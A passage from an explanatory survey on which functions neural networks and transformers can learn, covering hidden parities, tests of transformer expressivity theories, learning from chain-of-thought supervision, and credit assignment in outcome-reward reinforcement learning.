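Another theorem by Abbe and Sandon shows that the obstacles to training don't come from the functions alone. If some polynomial-time algorithm learns a class of functions from samples, then some polynomial-size network with specially chosen initial weights reaches almost the same accuracy after a polynomial number of gradient steps, each on one example. The same initial weights work for every target function in the class.

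The construction makes the network act like a small computer. Some of its weights serve as memory, and the gradient from each example changes them as the chosen algorithm would. A network built to carry out Gaussian elimination can thus learn parities by gradient descent, and the construction still works if each update contains a little noise.

This doesn't contradict the limit for large batches, because a gradient from one example can reveal that example's exact bits and label, while an average over many examples mixes them together. When m = 1, the 1/m in the formula for accuracy is 1, so the bound no longer rules anything out.

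Nobody trains language models from such a start. With ordinary random initial weights, no bit position is special, so Abbe and Sandon can extend a proof that training fails on random hidden sets to a typical fixed set. They also prove that training on one example at a time fails on parities if the initial weights and the updates contain enough noise. The universality theorem therefore gives no reason to expect ordinary training to succeed, but it does mean that any proof of failure must depend on the network and its initial weights. Even from a specially chosen start, training can't learn functions with a hidden cryptographic key, because there is no efficient learner to copy.

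The training data also affect whether a network learns a function. Suppose each bit is −1 only 10% of the time, so it averages 0.8, and the label is the product of three hidden bits. Each hidden bit then has a covariance of 0.64 − 0.512 × 0.8, or about 0.23, with the label, while every other bit has none. A learner can therefore find the hidden bits one by one, which is impossible when the bits are evenly split. In the cycle task, mixing in smaller graphs had a similar effect. Abbe and colleagues found that a model trained on sizes 2 to 7 together started to learn size 7 within 30,000 steps, while a model trained on size 7 alone had made no progress after 100,000.

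Whether training can reach a function therefore depends on the combination of network, initial weights and data, and on details such as batch size. The weights of a pretrained language model are also a special starting point, though nobody designed them to imitate a particular learning algorithm.

### Seven theories and 19 tasks

If so many factors affect how hard a function is to learn, a theory that considers only what a transformer can express should often overestimate what transformers learn. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, October 2026) compared the predictions of seven theories with experiments on 19 tasks. The tasks included majority, parity, looking up an item by position, adding binary numbers, checking nested brackets, and finding paths in graphs. Six of the theories concern expressivity. The seventh, sensitivity, concerns learning and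 applies to only nine of the tasks.

The main experiment used a transformer with four layers, a width of 256 and four attention heads, about three million weights in total. Separate models learned each task at input sizes from 8 to 256, with between 256 and 65,536 distinct training examples. Every run had 2,048 steps of 256 examples, and each configuration had five runs with different random seeds. The researchers rescaled accuracy so that 100% was a perfect score and, on most tasks, 0% matched the best constant guess. They called a task easy if at least one run reached 90% on new inputs at size 256.

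Another experiment trained models on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. It used three model sizes and nine position encodings, because the best encoding varied by task. The last experiment gave the tasks to five language models with reasoning switched off, at sizes up to 128. The table shows how many of each theory's predictions were correct.

| Theory | Main assumption | Trained size (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) | Language models (17 tasks) |
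|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each attention head reads one earlier position | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | Constant-depth circuits without threshold gates | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | Constant-depth circuits with threshold gates | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | Programs that count earlier positions | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | Computers exchanging messages in a few rounds | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | Little information passes from the start of the input to the rest | 12 | 8 | 8 |
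| Sensitivity | Functions sensitive to most bits are hard to learn | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| *Calling every task hard* | | 11 | 10 | 15 |

Predictions that a task was hard were right much more often than predictions that it was easy. In the main experiment, 34 of the 40 "hard" predictions were right (85%), compared with 47 of the 83 "easy" ones (57%). Some of this gap comes from the choice of tasks, since 11 of the 19 were hard. As the last row of the table shows, predicting that every task was hard would have beaten TC0 and MPC in all three experiments, and on the language models it would have beaten every theory.

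These predictions can differ from training results for good reasons. A prediction that a task is easy often rests on weights that somebody worked out by hand, and training may never find them. For TC0, "easy" means only that the theory doesn't rule the task out. When a prediction that a task is hard was wrong, the theory usually left out something that real attention can do. Star-free, AC0 and BAPO wrongly predicted that majority would be hard because they don't allow attention to average over the whole input. C-RASP allows averaging but not lookup by content, and it wrongly predicted that a simple lookup task would be hard.

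Most of the theories do not explain why parity was hard. At size 8 there are only 256 possible inputs. With 65,536 training examples, each input came up about 2,000 times per run on average, and a network with three million weights can easily store 256 answers. Yet accuracy on the training data was only 49.7% to 59.1% across the five runs. Star-free, AC0 and C-RASP correctly predicted that parity would be hard, but their predictions rest on limits to what a transformer can express, which cannot explain a failure at eight bits. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the failure to optimization and suspect that sensitivity is the closest to a correct explanation.

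Even that explanation is incomplete. The sensitivity theorem is about very long inputs, and Hahn and Rofin's transformers sometimes learned parity on 25 bits. The gradient signal from a hidden parity also isn't especially small at eight bits, where the bound on its typical length is 1/16 of G. The training recipe, which used a constant learning rate and only 2,048 steps, probably contributed a lot to the failure at size 8. That failure is strong evidence that training can miss a function the network can express, but not that transformers in general cannot learn 8-bit parity.

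Results on other tasks also suggested failures of learning. Small transformers could not learn to check whether a given edge appeared in a list when the only label was the final answer. When the query came before the list and every edge had its own label, they solved the task at every size except 128, where the best run reached 87%. Because that set-up changed two things, the extra labels may not fully explain the improvement. Parities of two or three hidden bits counted as easy, as all seven theories predicted, but at each size from 64 upwards, at most one run in 25 succeeded.

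The language models were GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of which is among the newest. With reasoning off, the only two kinds of task they reliably solved at size 128 were checking whether every bit is 1 and checking whether an edge is in a list. The small transformers had learned majority easily but not the edge task, whereas the language models failed on majority. Architecture alone evidently doesn't determine what a model learns, since the language models also differ from the small transformers in their data, their training and how they split text into tokens.

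The researchers then tested GPT-5 with reasoning switched on, at medium effort. It solved most of the tasks up to size 128, including parity. The exceptions were nested brackets, binary addition, and checking whether the bits at three given positions are all 1. The bracket task required the model to list every legal next symbol after each prefix, and this unusual format may have caused the failure. On addition, 3% to 25% of the answers ran out of tokens, depending on the format, but excluding them would not have changed which tasks counted as solved. GPT-5's weights were the same with reasoning on and off, so training had taught it to compute parity in written steps, even though it failed at parity without reasoning.

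## Learning when the intermediate steps are shown

Gradient training on answers alone can fail to learn the parity of a hidden set of bits because the gradient hardly depends on which bits are in the set. If the training data also include the intermediate steps, the network can learn each step separately, and each step depends on very few tokens.

In the earlier four-bit example, the hidden set is bits 1 and 3, so the input 1011 has the label 0. A chain that records the parity of the hidden bits read so far is 1, 1, 0, 0. The parity flips at bits 1 and 3, so both are in the set. It stays the same at bit 4, even though that bit is 1, so bit 4 is not in the set. Bit 2 remains unclear because it is 0 and would not flip the parity even if it were in the set. One example with its chain therefore settles three of the four positions, while the label alone gives a single equation that the set must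 satisfy.

For d input bits, the chain of thought replaces one function of up to d bits with d functions of two tokens each. For each input bit, the learner only has to find out whether to add it to the running parity or ignore it.

### Counting for 20 bits

The number of examples the chain saves depends on the learner. Suppose first that the learner knows how the chain works. Each random example has a one-half chance of showing whether a given position is in the set, so after 11 examples the chance that any of the 20 positions is still undetermined is below 1%. Gaussian elimination needs 27 examples to find the set from the labels with the same confidence, so the chain saves this learner only 16 examples.

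The chain helps gradient training far more. Suppose that each chain token could depend on any one or two of the tokens before it. The last chain token has 39 tokens before it (20 input bits and 19 running parities), so there are 780 possibilities for it. Without the chain, there are 1,048,576 possible hidden sets. The gradient's signal shrinks as the number of candidates grows, so it is much larger with the chain.

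| For d = 20 | Answer only | With the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Functions to learn | 1, of up to 20 bits | 20, of two tokens each |
| Candidates for each function | 1,048,576 | At most 780 |
| Examples for an exact learner (1% failure) | 27 | 11 |
| Examples before gradient noise falls to the size of the signal | About 1 million | About 800 |
| Fewest gradient steps that the earlier bound allows (τ = 0.01) | 105 | 1 |

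The last two rows show that the obstacle is gone, but not that training succeeds. Several groups have proved that training succeeds, each for a simplified network.

### From pairs of bits to any efficient program

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) gave the first such proof. The task is to compute the parity of a subset containing half of the d input bits. The chain gives the parities of pairs of these bits, then of pairs of pairs, and so on up to the answer. The network is a wide recurrent one trained with teacher forcing, which means it always sees the correct earlier steps during training. The required width and number of gradient updates grow polynomially with the length of the chain, but exponentially with the number of tokens that each step depends on. Both therefore stay polynomial in d when each step combines two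 tokens. A direct answer depends on d/2 bits, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for it.

The proof extends to every function in P. Each has a polynomial-size circuit, and the chain can list the output of each gate. Under the cryptographic assumptions discussed earlier, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all of these functions without the steps.

Wies and colleagues also trained transformers the size of BERT-base, a language model from 2018, on hidden parities. The model easily learned the 32-bit task when it was shown the intermediate steps, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million training iterations.

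The network can be even simpler, such as a linear predictor, which scores each possible next token by a weighted sum of the earlier ones and picks the highest score. It cannot compute the parity of two bits a and b in one step, but it can if it first writes an intermediate token h, which is 1 if a + b is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. It then writes 1 if a + b − 2h is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. For example, if a = b = 1, then h is 1 and the second token is 0, which is correct. This works because picking the highest-scoring token at each step is a nonlinear operation.

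*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) uses this to show that a linear predictor with T written tokens can compute any circuit of T threshold gates. Linear predictors are also efficiently learnable, so with the right chains as training data they can learn any function that a program computes efficiently. In an experiment, a 775-million-parameter network without attention learned to multiply four-digit numbers from chains that wrote out the schoolbook method. It got 96.9% of products exactly right for unseen pairs of numbers, the same as a fine-tuned transformer with seven billion parameters. The detailed chains evidently mattered more than attention, though a special token for each product of two digits also helped.

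### The price in tokens

When the intermediate steps are shown, the difficulty lies in obtaining training data that contains them. Malach defines the *length complexity* of a class of functions as the smallest number of tokens with which a given kind of predictor can compute every function in the class. For parities on n bits, linear predictors need only about log n tokens.

Predictors that can do more in one step need fewer tokens but are harder to train. Suppose the answer depends on 64 of 128 input bits. Combining those bits two at a time takes 63 tokens, four at a time takes 21, and eight at a time takes 9. But at the first step, the learner has to find the right pair among 8,128, the right four among about 10.7 million, or the right eight among about 1.4 trillion. If each step combines k bits, the resources that gradient methods need grow exponentially with k.

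### Gradient training of a transformer

Kim and Suzuki proved that, with teacher forcing, a single gradient update on enough examples teaches their small transformer, described earlier, any hidden parity whose number of bits is a power of two. However, its feed-forward part is fixed in advance to multiply two bits, and its attention depends only on position, so it only has to learn which positions to attend to.

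They also removed teacher forcing, so during training the model builds each step on its own earlier outputs, though the targets are still the correct intermediate parities. Early in training these outputs are nearly meaningless, and their errors would spoil the later gradients. To prevent this, the model uses extra data to check whether its earlier steps carry any information, and a filter sets the next output to zero if they do not. The model then learns the steps level by level, in a number of updates that grows only logarithmically.

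*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) measures how many training examples are needed instead of how many updates. It finds that transformers trained on chains of thought for parity need exponentially fewer examples than transformers trained without them. The analysis assumes that each new token depends on exactly one token in the context, which is a narrow condition even for this literature.

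### Visible and hidden chains

Malach's theorem allows a different predictor at each step, but a language model uses the same weights for every token. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies a single next-token rule that generates the whole chain. It compares learning from all T tokens of the chain with learning from only the last token, which is the answer.

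When there are two possible tokens and the class of next-token rules has VC dimension V, the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to V log T if the chain of T tokens is visible and to VT if it is hidden. A visible chain has T prefixes, and the learner only has to check the rule's prediction after each one. If the chain is hidden, up to about 2^T different continuations could lie between the question and the answer. The bounds grow with the logarithms of these counts, which are log T and about T. For a chain of 1,000 tokens, V is multiplied by about 10 if the chain is visible and by 1,000 if it is hidden.

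For some classes, the linear growth with hidden chains is unavoidable, but the earlier bound for finite classes does not depend on chain length, whether the chain is visible or hidden.

The gap in computing time is harder to avoid. Joshi and colleagues consider simple rules that write 1 if a weighted sum of the last d bits reaches a threshold. If the chain is visible, each token gives a linear inequality for the weights, and linear programming solves the inequalities in polynomial time. If the chain is hidden, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the answers, assuming that constant-depth threshold circuits are hard to learn. This assumption holds if, for example, RSA encryption is hard to break.

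Using the same rule at every step also lets a short program run for a long time. Joshi and colleagues construct a class of rules that can simulate Turing machines, and the number of examples needed to learn one depends mainly on the size of the program and hardly on its running time. As in the earlier simulation of a Turing machine, the rule has to use tokens from far back in the chain, which they point out attention does naturally.

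### Does a longer chain need more examples?

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) removes the remaining log T for visible chains, proving a bound on the number of training examples needed that does not depend on the chain's length. It also shows that for hidden chains, this number can grow with length at nearly any rate between constant and linear, depending on the class.

In July, Li found the best possible bound. Learning to reproduce entire chains exactly takes no more examples, up to a constant factor, than the standard worst-case bound for learning the next-token rule alone. Although one wrong token makes the whole chain wrong, a longer chain also tests the same rule in more places, so each training example rules out more wrong candidates.

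Li's learner is impractical because, for every new question, it has to build a graph of all the chains that the class could produce on the training questions and the new one. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) replaces it with several predictors, each trained on a random resample of the data, that choose each token by majority vote. For 1,000-token chains and a 1% chance of failure, 18 predictors are enough. A single predictor that fits all the training chains may need log T times more examples because it can go wrong at any step, whereas the vote fails only if most of the predictors go wrong at the same step. With a two-token vocabulary, the voting method matches Li's bound. A larger vocabulary may add a factor of the logarithm of its size.

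Altabaa and colleagues call the method efficient because it makes few calls to a procedure that finds a rule matching every training chain. Nobody has proved that gradient training finds such a rule for large transformers. All these bounds also assume that one deterministic rule in the class generated every chain.

### Chains longer than those in training

Parity is a strange choice for testing written steps, because a transformer can express it in one pass. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, proved that gradient descent can also teach a one-layer transformer to track a state through a list of moves, as in the problem of rearranging five objects. That problem requires written steps if TC0 and NC1 differ, so here the steps help the transformer both express the solution and learn it.

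How far the learned chain extends depends on how many moves lead from one state to another. If the state is the full order of the five objects, exactly one of the 120 rearrangements leads from any given order to any other. In problems of this kind, attention becomes sharply focused on the next move during training, and training on short problems carries over to much longer ones. If the state is only the position of one object, 24 rearrangements take it from place 1 to place 3. Some attention then goes to irrelevant moves, and the model generalizes only to a constant multiple of its training length.

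Huang and colleagues overcome this limit by training the model on its own chains. A model trained on chains of one length solves problems twice as long, and its solutions become the next training set, so people need to supply chains only for the short problems. Ten rounds can multiply the length by 1,024, up to the maximum that the model's size allows. Their experiments agreed with both predictions. The guarantee covers only a specially designed task and a transformer without position encodings.

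### How errors add up

A model trained with teacher forcing has to work from its own steps when it answers a new question. If it gets each step right with 99% probability, independently of the others, it completes a 100-step chain without error 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step chain about once in 23,000 attempts. With 99.99% accuracy per step, it completes the 1,000-step chain without error 90% of the time.

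Wies and colleagues show that the error rate of the answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the steps, each measured when the earlier steps are correct. This bound does not assume that errors are independent. If each of one thousand steps has an error rate of 0.01%, the answer is wrong at most 10% of the time. Malach's theorem uses the same reasoning and requires an error of at most ε/T per step to keep the error of a T-step chain below ε.

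Accuracy need not decay exponentially with chain length, though, because errors can cluster. An average error rate of 1% over 100 steps means that 63% of chains contain an error if the errors are independent, but it may also mean that 1% of chains are wrong at every step and the rest are perfect. Li's theorem is possible because a learner can keep the number of bad chains small even when the chains are long. Some chains also reach the right answer despite containing errors. In a running parity, two errors cancel out, so a model with 99% accuracy per step and independent errors gets the right answer to a 100-step problem 57% of the time, which is barely better than guessing.

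### One hard step in an easy chain

The theorems assume that somebody supplies correct chains made of easy steps. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025), in *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*, doubt that this often happens. They argue that if we have the exact steps of an efficient algorithm, we usually have the algorithm too, so there is little reason to learn it. This is a fair point about multiplication, but people can often demonstrate a skill that they could not turn into a program. Their stronger objection is that people word the same step in many ways, and several different next steps may be reasonable, so no deterministic rule predicts the next token.

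They also construct chains on which imitation fails. In one version, the input has 40 random bits, and the first step is the parity of a hidden subset of 20. Each of the next 16 steps combines the previous value with one more bit. Under teacher forcing, the model receives the correct first step and soon learns the later steps perfectly. It never learns the first step, which is a hard parity to learn. Its average accuracy per step in training is about 97%, but it answers only half of new questions correctly.

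This is an example of distribution drift. The model learned what to do after a correct first step, but in use it often has to continue from a wrong one. The answer depends on only four input bits, because the others cancel out, so the model could have learned it directly. Instead, it learns to copy the pattern from the previous token, which works perfectly in training and is easier to find. If the task consists of 20 such problems side by side, the model gets all of them right about once in a million attempts.

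The example depends on a chain that does a hard computation in a single step. Writing out the running parities for that step would solve the problem. But people who write real solutions often leave out steps, and they can't tell which missing steps a model can learn to fill in through gradient training.

### Textbooks leave out the dead ends

In the other main example, the model must find a free path through a graph with two parallel rows. A hidden parity determines which of the two starting points leads to the exit, and after the start the model only has to follow the free edges. A model that imitates correct paths therefore guesses the start and fails half the time. A solver that could recognize a dead end and go back would need at most two attempts, but the training data contain no dead ends.

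Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose the Diligent Learner, an algorithm that trains a model to search. At each point the model can write a new step, mark the solution as finished, or return to an earlier step. Training starts with correct chains that are missing only their last step. The model generates several endings for each, and a checker identifies the correct ones. The failures become examples of when to go back. Training then repeats from one step earlier, using what the model has already learned about the later steps.

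The guarantee needs a reliable checker and two further assumptions. The model must be able to learn to propose a correct next step with at least some fixed probability γ. It must also be able to learn, once a wrong chain has become long enough, to return to the last correct step. If chains have fewer than T steps, counting the question as the first, the model gets

B = ⌈ln(T/δ) / γ⌉

attempts at each step, and it finds a correct solution with probability at least 1 − 4δ after going back at most (B − 1)(T − 1) times.

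For example, if γ is one half, T is 50 and δ is 0.01, the model gets 18 attempts at each step, goes back at most 833 times and succeeds at least 96% of the time. A model that couldn't go back and was right half the time at each of 48 steps would succeed about 4 times in 10¹⁵ attempts.

In the same example, the lemma assumes that the model misjudges where to return to in at most 1 of 20,000 wrong chains. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that the model can go back too little more often than this, as long as it very rarely goes back too far. Even this is a demanding assumption. The last point in the graph shows that the start was wrong, but a failed attempt at a proof may not show which idea to give up, or even whether the approach was wrong or merely unfinished.

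Imitation can also teach search if the data include it. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that gradient training can teach a two-layer transformer depth-first search, which follows one branch until it gets stuck and then returns to the previous point. The training chains show the dead ends and the returns, and the trained model can search graphs it has not seen. This answers the claim that imitation lacks search, but only for carefully designed data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua would reply that records of failed attempts are rare, and that a student makes different mistakes from the teacher who wrote the records.

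### What the steps give away

Supervised chains let a model learn more functions by giving it more information about each one. With 20-bit parity, each example carries 20 labels instead of one, and these labels point directly to the hidden bits. The most extreme case is a cipher such as AES-128, which begins by adding its key to the input, bit by bit and modulo 2. Anyone who sees the input and the result of this first step can subtract one from the other and read off all 128 bits of the key. A single chain, written by someone who already had the key, therefore makes it trivial to learn a function that no known algorithm can feasibly learn from its answers.

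## How a reward for the final answer teaches the steps

A reward for the final answer scores the whole attempt, without labeling each step the way a written chain does. Working out which steps deserve the reward is called credit assignment. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) note in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that it is especially hard for long attempts, because many different combinations of actions could have led to the same outcome.

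REINFORCE gives every token in a rollout the same credit, so it can separate useful steps from irrelevant ones only by averaging over many rollouts. A step that makes success more likely appears more often in successful rollouts than in failed ones, so its credit accumulates, while the credit of irrelevant steps cancels out. How well this works depends on how strongly each correct step is associated with success.

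### The task-advantage ratio

Barzilai and colleagues measure this association in a simplified model of reasoning. The model has a fixed set of skills (which they call tasks), each of which reads the text so far and writes one token. A chain of S steps is a series of S choices among these skills. Training changes only the probability of choosing each skill at each step, so it can teach the model when to use a skill such as multiplication, but not how to multiply. These probabilities depend on the position in the chain but not on what the model has already written.

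For a given skill at a given step, let A be the event that the model chooses it. The task-advantage ratio is

ρ = P(correct answer | A) / P(correct answer | not A).

The other steps follow the model's current probabilities, so the ratio can change during training.

Suppose the model chooses a skill in 50 of 100 rollouts. Of these, 30 succeed, compared with 20 of the other 50, so ρ is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The skill appears in 60% of the successful rollouts but only 50% of all rollouts, so training on the successful ones makes it more likely. In general, the expected change in the skill's score before the softmax is

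ηγ² [P(A | correct) − P(A)] = ηγ² P(A | correct) (1 − P(A)) (1 − 1/ρ),

where η is the step size and γ is a constant for how strongly a chosen skill favours its token. In the example, the part after ηγ² is 0.6 × 0.5 × (1 − 1/1.5) = 0.1. A ratio above 1 makes the skill more likely, and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, whether or not the step is correct.

This formula applies when training uses only successful rollouts. The average update in ordinary REINFORCE points in the same direction but is multiplied by the overall success rate, so learning is slow when success is rare.

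### Learning time and chain length

The main theorem assumes that the correct skill at every step has a ratio of at least 1 + α and that every other skill has a ratio below 1. This must remain true for as long as no correct skill becomes less likely than it was at the start. Training then reaches a success rate of at least 1 − ε, with high probability, after

T = C (1 + 1/α) S² log(S/m) / m²

updates. Here C is a constant, and m is the smaller of ε and the lowest initial probability of any correct skill. Doubling the length of the chain therefore roughly quadruples the number of updates.

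The assumption holds, for example, if the model can sometimes recover from a mistake. If each wrong choice independently leaves a chance λ of still getting the answer right, the ratio for the correct choice is 1/λ. When λ is one half, the ratio is 2 at every step, however long the chain.

However, the theorem gives the number of updates, and the number of rollouts can be much larger. The batch size in the proof also grows roughly as S², so the number of successful rollouts grows roughly as S⁴. That total excludes the failures the trainer has to discard. If λ is one half and the model initially picks the right skill half the time, each step multiplies the chance of success by 0.75. About 1 attempt in 315 then succeeds with 20 steps, but only about 1 in 3 trillion succeeds with 100 steps, so the model almost never produces a success to learn from, despite the constant advantage at every step.

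### Parity, where the advantage almost disappears

In the parity version of this model, the chain goes through the d input bits in order. At each bit, the model either multiplies its running value by the bit or copies the value unchanged. The correct choice depends on whether the bit is in the hidden set, and the base model picks each option half the time.

Four bits, with bits 1 and 3 in the hidden set, allow 16 series of choices. One always gives the right answer, and the other 15 give it half the time, because different parities are uncorrelated. If the first choice is correct, 8 series remain, and their average success rate is (1 + 7 × ½)/8, or 56.25%. If the first choice is wrong, the average is 50%. The ratio of the two rates is 1.125.

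With d bits, a correct choice raises the success rate from ½ to ½ + 2^(−d), so the ratio of the new rate to the old is 1 + 2^(−(d−1)) and α is 2^(−(d−1)). For two success rates near 50%, the sampling error of their difference is about 1/√n for n rollouts, so detecting a difference of 2^(−d) takes about 2^(2d) rollouts.

| Bits | Success rate after a correct choice | Ratio | Rollouts needed to detect the advantage |
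|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56.25% | 1.125 | about 256 |
| 10 | 50.1% | 1.002 | about 1 million |
| 20 | 50.0001% | 1.000002 | about 10¹² |

The supervised gradient for hidden parities suffers from the same shortage of signal. The attempts do provide enough information, because checking one reveals the correct one-bit label even when the attempt fails, and Gaussian elimination needs only 27 such labels. Training takes 10¹² rollouts because the method uses only how often each choice coincides with success.

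The advantage is also much larger if the base model is better. If it makes each choice correctly with probability 0.9, the success rate after a correct choice is ½ + ½ × 0.9¹⁹, or about 57%, and the ratio is about 1.14. This fits the parity experiment by Tsilivis and colleagues, in which GRPO worked quickly on a transformer that already wrote some correct chains.

### A reward that teaches the wrong steps

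A correct step can also have a ratio below 1. In another example from Barzilai and colleagues, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more tokens, each 1 or 2. The verifier accepts only the sequences 111, 211 and 122. Writing 11 is always right, but writing 22 is right only when the prompt is 1.

Let p be the initial probability of writing 1 at each step. If the model writes 1 at one step, it succeeds when the other token is also 1, which has probability p. If it writes 2, it succeeds when the other token is also 2 and the prompt is 1, which has probability (1 − p)/2. The ratio for the correct choice is therefore

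ρ = 2p/(1 − p),

which is above 1 only if p is above 1/3.

With very large batches, training reaches 100% accuracy if p starts above 1/3. If p starts below 1/3, the model settles on 2, 2, which gives 50% accuracy. The initial accuracy, p² + (1 − p)²/2, may not predict the outcome. A model that starts at p = 0.25 goes from 34.4% to 50%, while one that starts at p = 0.4 goes from 34.0% to 100%. In the p = 0.25 run, accuracy rises even as the correct chain becomes less and less likely.

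Gradient training gets stuck because changing only one of the two tokens from 2 to 1 reduces the success rate to zero. The failure isn't caused by too little data or too small a network. There are only four possible pairs of tokens, and a learner that tried each a few dozen times would find the best one.

The threshold depends on how the trainer weights the prompts. GRPO gives extra weight to prompt 2, which the model solves less often, so with large groups the same calculation gives a threshold of 1/4. If the trainer retried every prompt until it had one success, the threshold would disappear, because half of the training examples would come from prompt 2, where only 1, 1 passes.

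### Landscapes without traps

The average reward can be pictured as a landscape in which each point is a possible policy and its height is that policy's average reward. Rubin and Ringel (2026) prove in *RLVR Landscapes for Iterated Multiplications Can Be Benign* that some of these landscapes have no traps. They define a trap as a policy from which no single change raises the reward, even after any number of changes that leave it the same.

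Their task is to combine T input symbols one at a time, using a fixed table in which every row and column contains each symbol once. Parity is the case with two symbols, and addition modulo 5 is a case with five. They also use a five-symbol quasigroup, which need not be associative. Each input symbol rearranges the possible running results, much like a move in the five-object problem. The model writes one token per symbol, and only the last token earns a reward.

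The policy is a lookup table rather than a transformer. It has a separate entry for each combination of step, input symbol and previous token, and each entry stores the probability of each next token. The theorem assumes that inputs are uniformly random and that steps don't share entries. Under these assumptions, changing one entry at a time can bring any deterministic table to 100% accuracy without any change lowering the reward. Rubin and Ringel extend this result to tables that make random choices.

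The proof concerns collisions, in which the table writes the same token for two different running results and so loses the difference between them. The number of tokens equals the number of possible results, so if two results share a token, some other token is unused. The table's response to the unused token can change without affecting the final answer, and one of the two results can then switch to that token. Any consistent code works, so the tokens don't need to match the true running results.

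The study uses methods from the physics of spin glasses, disordered magnets in which many interacting spins can get stuck in poor arrangements. Each table entry is treated as a spin, and minus the reward is treated as energy. For parity, this makes it possible to count the tables at each level of reward. With ten bits, there are about 275 billion deterministic tables. Of these, 512 are perfect and 99.3% score exactly 50%, so a reward landscape with no traps can still be almost completely flat.

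### Getting stuck without a trap

Rubin and Ringel compared two ways of moving through these landscapes. The first, a local search, tried random changes to single entries and kept any that didn't lower the reward. The second, a version of RLVR, calculated the expected reward of every choice exactly instead of estimating it from rollouts. The table shows how many runs reached 100%.

| Task | Local search | Exact RLVR | Exact RLVR with resets |
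|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, 10 symbols | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Addition modulo 5, 8 symbols | 60 of 60 | 17 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| Quasigroup, 8 symbols | 60 of 60 | 23 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Quasigroup, 7 symbols, policy also sees the next 3 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Rubin and Ringel attribute the difference to how each method behaves when several choices give the same reward. Local search keeps moving between them, which they call diffusion, until it finds a change that raises the reward. RLVR instead spreads its probability evenly over the equally good choices and stays there. The resets restored some of the diffusion by replacing 2% of the entries with random ones every ten rounds. In the last task, they raised the average reward from 0.76 to 0.94, but no run was perfect.

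So a landscape without traps doesn't guarantee that RLVR succeeds, even with perfect gradients. Noise in the gradient estimates is a separate problem. All 100 runs with exact gradients solved parity, but a trainer that estimates those gradients from rollouts has to detect small differences among rewards that are mostly random.

When the theorem's assumptions fail, traps appear: local maxima that a policy can't leave without lowering its score. If each bit repeats the previous one 90% of the time, some policies for parity get stuck on shortcuts that ignore one or two inputs and score 90% or 82%. Rubin and Ringel checked every possible table for up to eight bits and found that fewer than 0.01% of local maxima were traps, yet about one local search in eight ended in one. Traps were common when all steps had to share the same table entries, though escaping them would have required only a few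 extra wrong answers.

### Small transformers trained from scratch

Rubin and Ringel also trained a one-layer transformer with about 791,000 parameters on these tasks, rewarding only the last token. They used REINFORCE for 40,000 updates with batches of 512. Training started with inputs of one symbol and moved to longer ones whenever accuracy passed 90%, up to 21 symbols.

They varied the entropy coefficient, which sets how much extra reward the model gets for keeping its choices random. The table shows results on new inputs of eight symbols. Random guessing would score 50% on parity and 20% on the other tasks.

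| Entropy coefficient | Parity | Addition modulo 5 | Quasigroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | All seeds at chance | All seeds at chance | All seeds at chance |
| 0.3 | At chance | 5 of 8 seeds above 95%, mean 87% | 3 of 8 seeds above 95%, mean 77% |
| 1 | 2 of 5 seeds succeeded | All 5 seeds succeeded, mean 99% | Mean 22% |

With a coefficient of 0.1 or less, no seed got beyond two symbols. At 0.3, the successful seeds reached 18 symbols on addition and 20 on the quasigroup. Before trying such strong randomness, Rubin and Ringel tried GRPO, other training methods and different curricula, all of which failed at four symbols.

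These runs show that a reward for the last token alone can teach a transformer a long series of steps without demonstrations. They are weaker evidence that a high entropy coefficient is the general remedy, because the best value differed by task and all of the runs also relied on starting with short inputs. The coefficients that worked were 10 to 100 times larger than usual, and Rubin and Ringel expect values that large to damage a pretrained model.

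The transformer can follow at least some of the escape routes that exist for tables. Rubin and Ringel trained it to copy successive tables along three of these routes, then moved its weights in a straight line from each copy to the next. The reward never fell during 159 of the 180 moves, and the largest drop was 0.2 percentage points. This shows only that the routes exist for the transformer, not that training with noisy gradients would find them.

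### Why only one of the models has a trap

Barzilai and colleagues found a trap in a problem with only two steps, while Rubin and Ringel proved that much longer problems have none. Apart from the tasks, the main difference is that Rubin and Ringel's lookup tables can respond differently to each previous token, whereas the policy Barzilai and colleagues studied chooses each step without regard to what it has written so far.

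This freedom removes the trap from the three-token example if the first choice can depend on the prompt and the second on the token just written. A model stuck on 2, 2 never writes 1 first, so it can change what it would write after a 1 without losing reward. Once it would follow a 1 with another 1, it can start writing 1 first when the prompt is 2, which raises its accuracy from 50% to 100%. With exact gradients, training then succeeds from any p between 0 and 1.

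The two studies' results on parity are also consistent. Every correct choice has an advantage, so the theorem of Barzilai and colleagues applies and training eventually succeeds. In their parity problem, training doesn't get stuck, but the gradient is so small that sampling noise hides it.

A language model has features of both. It can respond to everything it has written, which gives it ways to escape poor local optima, but it uses the same weights at every step, which may rule some of them out. So when a training run stalls, the reward curve alone doesn't show whether the model is stuck at a poor local optimum, is on a plateau, or has a useful gradient hidden by noise. More rollouts help only in the last case.

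### When outcomes contain enough information

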